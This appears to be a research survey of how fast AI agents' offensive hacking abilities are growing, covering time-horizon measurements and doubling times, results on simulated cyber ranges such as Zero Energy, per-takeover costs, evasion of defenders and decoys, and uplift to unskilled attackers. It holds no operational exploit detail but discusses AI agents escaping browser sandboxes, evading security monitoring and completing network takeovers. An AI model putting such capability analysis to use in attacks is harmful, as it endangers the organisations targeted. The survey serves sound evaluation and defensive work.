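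A criminal gang doesn't need legal authority and can rent its infrastructure, so the same model might make it dangerous within weeks. How fast attack tools spread therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tool. With AI, technical skill and the ability to complete long attacks seem likely to spread almost as fast as a leaked exploit, at least among people who already make a living from hacking. The record of cyber forces suggests that the ability to run patient operations against chosen targets will spread more slowly.

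That record is the weakest part of the case for delay because it comes entirely from a period when only people could supply judgement. In the intrusion that Dragos investigated, the attackers' model identified a target they weren't looking for. With a model like that, WannaCry's makers might have learned about the advantages of the accounting software as well as the bugs in their own code. They would still have had to take the advice and wait two months. If small groups with no history of careful work start running operations as well prepared as NotPetya soon after a new model comes out, then the skills of an organisation are spreading as quickly as files can be copied.

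## Measured growth in the length of hacking tasks AI can do

What a copied model adds to its new owner's abilities depends on how much work it can do unaided. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by the length of the hacking tasks that AI agents can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. They estimate that this length has doubled about every five months since 2024, and that two models from spring 2026 were well ahead of that trend.

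### From expert working time to a doubling time

The method comes from METR, which developed it for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which is roughly this:

1. Skilled people attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates.
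2. An agent attempts every task, six times in METR's case. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the agent's time horizon.
5. They do the same for other models and fit an exponential trend to the horizons by release date.

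The curve in the third step is a logistic curve. If *L* is the length of a task and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^β)

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (*L*/*H*)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *H* · 4^(−1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and only a sixteenth if β is 0.5. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes could therefore go with a 50% horizon of about one hour or of more than four, and nobody should compare an 80% figure from one study with a 50% figure from another.

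The trend in the last step is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *t* is the number of months since some starting date, *H*₀ is the horizon on that date and *d* is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope 1/*d*.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Nor does the agent have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

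In measuring task length, METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, a crude attacker who tries one known exploit on ten thousand servers is doing a very short task, however long it takes to try them all.

### Estimates for hacking tasks

AISI tests models on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, for example in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the others. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model is estimated to complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

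AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time held at both 50% and 80% reliability. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon and measures growth from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Because few models went into this fit, AISI repeated it leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends.

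Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, had already found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, using five public sets of exercises. The best models of July 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters later listed the weaknesses of this rough research note: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks were competition puzzles.

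Lyptus Research, a non-profit group that grew out of this work, followed with a larger study in 2026. It used 291 tasks, some built on real software flaws, and ten security professionals helped set the human times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of a little over three hours, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, equates with about half a working day for a professional.

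The endpoints of the longer trend imply an average of one doubling every 9.9 months. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 30 seconds in 2019, and reaching three hours in 2026 took growth by a factor of 360, or 8.5 doublings. But the growth wasn't even. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Clark's newsletter, notes that the two newest models are above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

The levels in these studies are much less comparable than the growth rates. Going from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's 3.1 hours is five doublings, yet only about seven months separate the two sets of models. The studies differed in their tasks, human times and number of attempts, which probably explains most of the gap, so it doesn't show that hacking ability doubled every six weeks.

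### The trend for software tasks

METR's measurements for software cover more models and provide a check on the hacking figures, although METR's tasks also include some cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

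Those two calculations used mostly the same models, so the shorter doubling time came largely from the change of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The groups measuring hacking had fewer models, so a similar change of tasks could easily move their doubling times by a month or more.

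METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, with results for newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

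| Estimate | Kind of task | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | Previous five years | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
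| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Software | Up to autumn 2026 | 3.6 months |

Estimated doubling times depend more on the starting date than on whether the tasks involve hacking or software. Both Lyptus and METR get much shorter doubling times when they leave out the early models. For the period since late 2024, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data at 80% reliability, close to the 4.7 months it found for hacking. If progress has accelerated, the recent figures are the better guide, but a short period contains few models, so one unusually good or bad release can noticeably change the estimate.

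### From 16 minutes to eight hours

The formula can also forecast when models will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, so the horizon has to grow 30-fold, which is about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). At AISI's first estimate of eight months per doubling, that would take about 39 months, until around the end of 2028. At its second estimate of 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months, until around the end of summer 2027.

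By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, succeeding on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had been released only about eight months earlier.

If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was eight hours, the horizon had doubled about every seven weeks. That estimate is poor because it depends on two models and six tasks. If the six tasks are a random sample of eight-hour hacking tasks, a model that can solve 80% of all such tasks would solve all six 26% of the time (0.8^6), and one that can solve 60% would do so about 5% of the time. Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon could therefore be somewhat shorter than eight hours. But even a two-hour horizon would be ahead of the trend, since a doubling time of 4.7 months predicts a two-hour horizon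 only in November 2026.

In June 2026, Epoch AI looked at the same jump without using human completion times. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

These figures suggest a smaller jump than AISI's six tasks do. At 4.7 months per doubling, the trend would have taken the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 40 by April 2026, and a seven-month lead multiplies that by 2.8, to just under two hours. The conversion is rough, because a lead on the index need not equal the same lead in time horizon. Epoch AI also found that scores on many of the tests first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better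 model to score higher. Even so, the result is a reason to treat eight hours as the high end of estimates for the horizon after the jump.

Forecasts for software tasks have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, which was already more than the long-run trend implied. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. Her 80th percentile had been around 40 hours, which is about the horizon GPT-6 Astra has since reached.

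Progress in hacking also continued after the spring models. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, though that kind of result can't be converted into a time horizon.

### Errors in the human times

If the human completion times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too. This moves the line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. METR thinks its times are probably too long compared with everyday work, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that job every day.

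Other errors go the opposite way. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that METR gave people an eight-hour limit and counted only the times of those who succeeded. If slow people tend to give up or run out of time, the recorded average is too short, and so are the horizons.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

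An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. This is a serious possibility for hacking, since AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. (METR had timed people on just five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.) Suppose the short tasks have the right times but the experts guessed eight hours for tasks that really take four. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours is 4.9 doublings, but growth to four hours is only 3.9, so a true doubling time of 5.9 months would look like 4.7. If the experts guessed too low for the long tasks, growth would really be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks seem too short and lead METR to underestimate the growth.

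The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

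Fithian found a range in which horizons lengthen with little gain in underlying ability, which may explain part of the acceleration in hacking. If Sonnet 4.5 was on AISI's 4.7-month trend, the 80% horizon grew from about three minutes in late 2024 to a little over 30 minutes in February 2026, which is almost exactly that range. AISI's tasks may not share this pattern, but if they do, the 4.7-month figure overstates how fast the underlying ability was growing. The pattern does not account for the jump to Mythos Preview, because most of the increase from 16 minutes to eight hours lies beyond that range.

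### Token limits and tests that run out

Token limits make the measured time horizons too short. They probably also cause the tests to understate growth, because AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks, 40 times as many as in the time-horizon tests.

Lyptus measured a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. However, AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* explains that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. This second chance would have raised the model's score somewhat even without more tokens, so 10.5 hours is probably a little too high for a single attempt with ten million. The 3.1-hour figure is still too low for an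 attacker who can pay for more than two million tokens.

Tests that are too easy also make horizons look too short. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, so its tests can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon. METR had the same problem before its November update and warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

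Having few long tasks could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether those tasks suit the models, but the main effect is uncertainty. For Opus 4.6, METR's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at METR's recent pace. Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest. A reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concedes that METR could not measure Opus 4.6 accurately, but adds that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. All models attempt the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts their horizons together and often leaves their order unchanged.

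### Tasks without a defender

Real intrusions are messier than the exercises, so the measured horizons overstate the length of real attacks that AI can carry out. METR's agents struggled with messier tasks, and they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. If messiness always shortens the horizon by the same factor, the horizon for real attacks has the same doubling time as the horizon for exercises but lags behind it by a fixed number of months. For example, if the factor is eight and the doubling time is 4.7 months, the lag is about 14 months.

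Active defenders could limit the length of attacks that AI can reliably complete, as well as add a lag. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of catching an intruder during each part of an attack that would take an expert an hour. An agent with perfect technical skill would then complete an eight-hour attack only 43% of the time (0.9^8), and its 80% horizon would be 2.1 hours. Better programming would not raise that horizon. The agent would have to become harder to notice or finish before the team reacted, which its speed could help it do. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone also miss any help AI gives defenders. That help could raise the 10% chance of detection.

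Time horizons are also weak evidence about strategic skill, because they come mostly from tasks with answers that a program can check. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like a criminal's choice of victim, but a program can't check that choice either.

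A time horizon doesn't measure patience. The building-firm fraud might have taken 30 hours of work spread over four months. An agent with a time horizon of one working week could handle that much technical work, but it could still ruin the fraud by sending the false invoice on the first day.

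## Tests on simulated networks and real software

The hacking exercises used to measure the time horizons are self-contained, so they don't show much about how well an agent would run a whole operation. Cyber ranges test this more closely. They are simulated computer networks on which an agent has to get from a starting point to a goal, choosing its own steps. Other tests use real software in which nobody has planted a flaw. In April 2026 AISI reported the first complete takeover of a small, weakly defended range. By December it had reported that two models took over a hardened range in every run they completed.

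### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, covers an attack on a company's network from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI records how many steps an agent completes as well as whether it finishes. The network is undefended, so an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

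Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. Its much lower success rate on the range fits the idea that combining steps is harder than doing them individually.

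AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, up from three. By the chain calculation, that increase requires reliability per step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance.

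The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, are better evidence that the later version had improved. This range centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The later version was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

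| Reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
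| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI concludes from the two versions of Mythos Preview that cyber capability can jump without a new model release. Anyone who measures the pace of progress by release dates alone will miss such jumps or attribute them to the next model.

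The token budget greatly affects these results. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a larger budget. Some of its seven failures on The Last Ones may therefore have occurred because it ran out of tokens.

### Missed entrances and decoys

In June 2026, two months after the first takeover of The Last Ones, agents did much worse on a test from Fudan University in Shanghai. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities and eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. In the web tasks, an agent starts outside and has to find and exploit weaknesses in a company's internet-facing systems. In the network tasks, it is given an entry point and has to spread from there.

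They tested six systems, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. The best was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, which solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The same model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so differences between the tests must explain much of the gap. AISI's range starts the agent inside the network, whereas the web tasks require it to find a way in. The Fudan networks also contain machines with no weakness, on which an agent can waste a lot of effort.

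Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks with hints, which helps to separate failures to find a vulnerability from failures to exploit it. For web tasks, the more detailed hints tell the agent which pages contain vulnerabilities and what kind they are. With these more detailed hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. Without hints, it had therefore missed about half of the web vulnerabilities that it was able to exploit. But it still failed two-thirds of the web tasks with hints, so finding vulnerabilities was only part of its difficulty.

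Some of the networks are partly defended by decoys (fake systems that expose intruders), security software, or an operator that watches for suspicious behaviour and reacts. The agents walked into decoys and left warning signs, and their performance varied between runs. But they also got past some of the security software and discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular programs that Liu and colleagues had not included as tasks. The agents could thus do something technically difficult and still make a mistake that a careful human intruder would probably have avoided.

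This is the best evidence that models could not yet carry out whole attacks reliably by mid-2026. But the success rates probably don't describe the models of December 2026, because GPT-5.5 had done no better on The Last Ones than the first version of Mythos Preview and worse than the later one, and OpenAI's Astra models didn't come out until the autumn. The trouble with decoys and warning signs may have lasted longer, since a later test found hardly any improvement in evasion.

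In an August test, the American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic company network without human help. It scored them from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for falsely claiming a break-in. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished the attack, until a cheap piece of software for running the other models closed the gap. If cheap software can do that, it is harder to blame a failure on the model alone, and a ranking of models without such software is a poor guide to which of them an attacker could use.

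### Real software with no planted flaws

A simulated network can be easier to attack than its designers intended, because they had to choose which weaknesses to leave in it. Irregular's FrontierCyber test avoids this by using current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Each of its 226 challenges gives the model a security objective with no prepared route to it, and a program can check whether the model has met the objective. Some require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known vulnerability in a realistic setup.

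Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and not very accurate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The large gain on Easy challenges therefore isn't evidence that the model was mastering the tiers in order, and it would be risky to use this table to forecast when models will solve the Elite challenges.

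The zero on the Elite tier is evidence against a high success rate on such challenges, but a low one remains possible. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall total implies that the Elite tier contains at most about 30 challenges. A model that could solve 5% of such challenges would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time, while one that could solve a quarter would almost certainly solve at least one.

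GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the test. One, in a widely used database system, let the model run its own commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines what a web page can do. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

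OpenAI's own testers left that protection on. In an expert-led assessment, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI also reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Some of those vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious browser-engine flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. In one attack it used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

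OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. Based on this evidence, it said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. GPT-5.6 Sol had been at "High". Irregular is more cautious, considering GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but finding no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

The two conclusions can both be true, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the successes OpenAI describes in any detail are against one browser and one operating system. Those are among the most heavily defended programs that ordinary people use, so the rating is a reasonable precaution, though it goes somewhat beyond the published evidence, at least for the condition about zero-days.

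### Zero Energy

The other way to qualify as Critical is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The best evidence on that condition came three months later from Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its machines run security software.

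AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in that its designers left no deliberate way through. The agents received only an objective, to take control of the research area, and had no network passwords or internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated equipment fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A perfect score over 12 runs makes a true success rate much below 78% unlikely in this setting, but it doesn't prove perfect reliability. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

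GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding on every attempt in about two months. The test conditions may explain some of this jump. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI also didn't publish an average number of steps for Zero Energy, or a similar figure, that would show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. Because the attack is a long chain of steps, the model may have needed only a few more percentage points of reliability per step to succeed.

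AISI reports that the models carried out "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. One reason may be that models could find the planted weaknesses in those ranges with familiar methods and so had no need for research. Even so, an unsophisticated attacker would probably have failed on Zero Energy.

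### What a takeover costs

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the time and money behind the results.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per takeover | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per takeover | $429 | $168 |

OpenAI released the newer model only about two and a half months after its predecessor, and it was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. The fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), but the medians are a fairer guide to what an attacker would pay. AISI had spent five months building the range, and some news coverage compared that with the model's five hours. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing one. AISI has published no estimate of how long a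 human team would take.

A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, at roughly $2.30 per million. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on The Last Ones would cost about $230. An amateur with $1,000 and a few days, RAND's lowest tier of attacker, could pay for about six median runs against a network like Zero Energy. The amateur would need a version of the model without its safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, so access to the model limits such an attacker much more than the price of running it.

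### The head start on Zero Energy

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results measure the models' capability rather than what a member of the public could do with them. AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold in the network.

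This mistake weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network from outside. It weakens the comparison between models much less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, because that model still failed. The mistake is also fairly realistic. Specialists spent five months securing a small network, with a government review of the design, and still missed a serious error. A company with thousands of machines and a busy IT department probably has several serious errors in its network.

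Zero Energy also differs from a real company in ways that make it easier to attack and in ways that make it harder. It is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so an attacker has less to search through but also fewer careless passwords and neglected servers to exploit. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked any fixes released since September 2026. Both made the attack easier than it would be on a well-kept network. AISI used no human guidance. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve on them.

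That description is fair for technical ability, but doubtful as a guide to success against a company with a working security team, because Zero Energy had none. Its automatic protection could block an action, but no person or AI investigated what had happened or cut off the intruder.

### Stealth against a defender who responds

Tests of separate skills give some idea of how the Astra models might fare against such a team. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on network attacks, on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and on evasion, which means getting past security measures unnoticed. It scored 100% on each of the first two. On evasion it scored 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was much better at completing attacks. Average success on Irregular's longer scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, well above Mythos 5's score in June.

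One comparison between two models can't establish a trend, and the 22 exercises covered three skills, so only a handful tested evasion. But the result agrees with StealthBench, where agents were also inconsistent at staying hidden, and with the agents that fell for decoys in June.

Speed can partly make up for poor stealth. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and removing an intruder in each hour of an attack on a network like Zero Energy. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median run time, would finish before the intruder was removed only about 1% of the time (0.9^42.6). The chance would rise to about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and 57% at the time of the fastest run. In this example, the newer model is much more likely to finish its attack even though it is no better at concealment. The real gain would be smaller if working faster also made the agent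 easier to notice, as a burst of activity at night might.

A 20% success rate would still be enough for many criminals. A criminal who targeted a hundred victims could expect about twenty successes, at a median cost of under $170 per attempt. An attacker's poor stealth therefore does little to protect companies in general.

Few published tests include a defender who responds. Some of the Fudan networks come nearest, with decoys and operators who keep watch. The security company Alias Robotics has run tests in which an attacking AI and a defending AI operate on the same network at the same time, and some attacks were blocked while others succeeded. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* argues that fixed ranges severely underestimate the real risk. For a single intrusion, they more likely overestimate it, because a fixed range never locks the attacker out. The company also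 has a commercial interest in selling defensive AI. Still, its set-up is closer than most to a test against a responsive defender, since an agent would have to notice that the defender had reacted and change its plan.

Even with a defender who responds, these tests would cover only part of an attacker's strategy. AISI chose the target and the goal on all three of its ranges, so the agents never had to decide whom to attack or why. Zero Energy has no staff to deceive, and an agent there gains nothing by waiting a month. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, particularly the condition about "novel strategies". Those strategies were new technical routes through a network. Inventing them is impressive, but the building-firm fraudsters needed a different kind of judgement. The ranges therefore mainly measure how much of an attack chain an agent can complete unaided, though Zero Energy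 and FrontierCyber also measure technical difficulty. None of these tests would distinguish a patient attacker from one that acts as fast as it can.

In April, AISI was planning future ranges with active monitoring, automatic detection on each machine and defenders responding in real time. Zero Energy has automatic protection but no team watching or responding. Its next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. That should show how much the accidental head start mattered, but it won't show how long an agent could stay inside once someone was looking for it.

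## How soon unskilled attackers gain the abilities of leading models

The models that took over Zero Energy were the strongest available, and AISI had switched off their safeguards. Ordinary attackers have neither advantage. When they will gain similar abilities depends on how much skill a model's user still needs and how soon a comparable model becomes available without restrictions.

### Novices with chatbots, and agents without experts

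The best evidence on unskilled users comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave half of its 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half no AI. The participants, who included both novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

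On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. If half the participants were novices and all of them tried this chain, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The margin of error would then be roughly 20 points either way, so the true benefit to novices could be between zero and nearly 40 points. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which suggests that it was better at helping them start a chain than finish it.

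In later RAND work, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models from early 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no real hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process hung.

No novices took part in this second test. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, because the researchers contributed so little. That seems reasonable for these challenges. But the models were newer than those in the trial, and an agent ran the commands itself instead of leaving the user to carry out a chatbot's advice. The results don't separate the effects of these two changes. This matters for forecasting because people can switch from chatbots to agents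 only once, while the models may keep improving. One model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be a little low.

In the challenges, unlike in real life, the agents also knew what to attack. SC Media describes a test in which agents solved nine of ten challenges when researchers pointed them at a particular target. When the agents had to search a wider set of systems, they could not solve all nine again, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. An experienced user could have told them where to look, but on their own they jumped from one lead to another without examining any thoroughly.

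That may explain a result that seems to contradict RAND's hint that novices benefit most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams made sizeable gains with the agents, while less skilled teams got weaker results. The organisers did not assign the agents at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Still, AI could plausibly narrow the gap between users on tasks that an agent can finish alone and widen it on tasks where the agent needs good direction.

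### How far open-weight models trail

The models behind Claude Code are closed, so people can use them only through accounts that the provider can monitor and shut down. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately faces no such supervision. Several groups have therefore estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how many months open models lag behind closed ones. AISI gives both the same tests, finds the closed model whose results are most similar to the open model's, and counts the months between their release dates. The paper mainly studies two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

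| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
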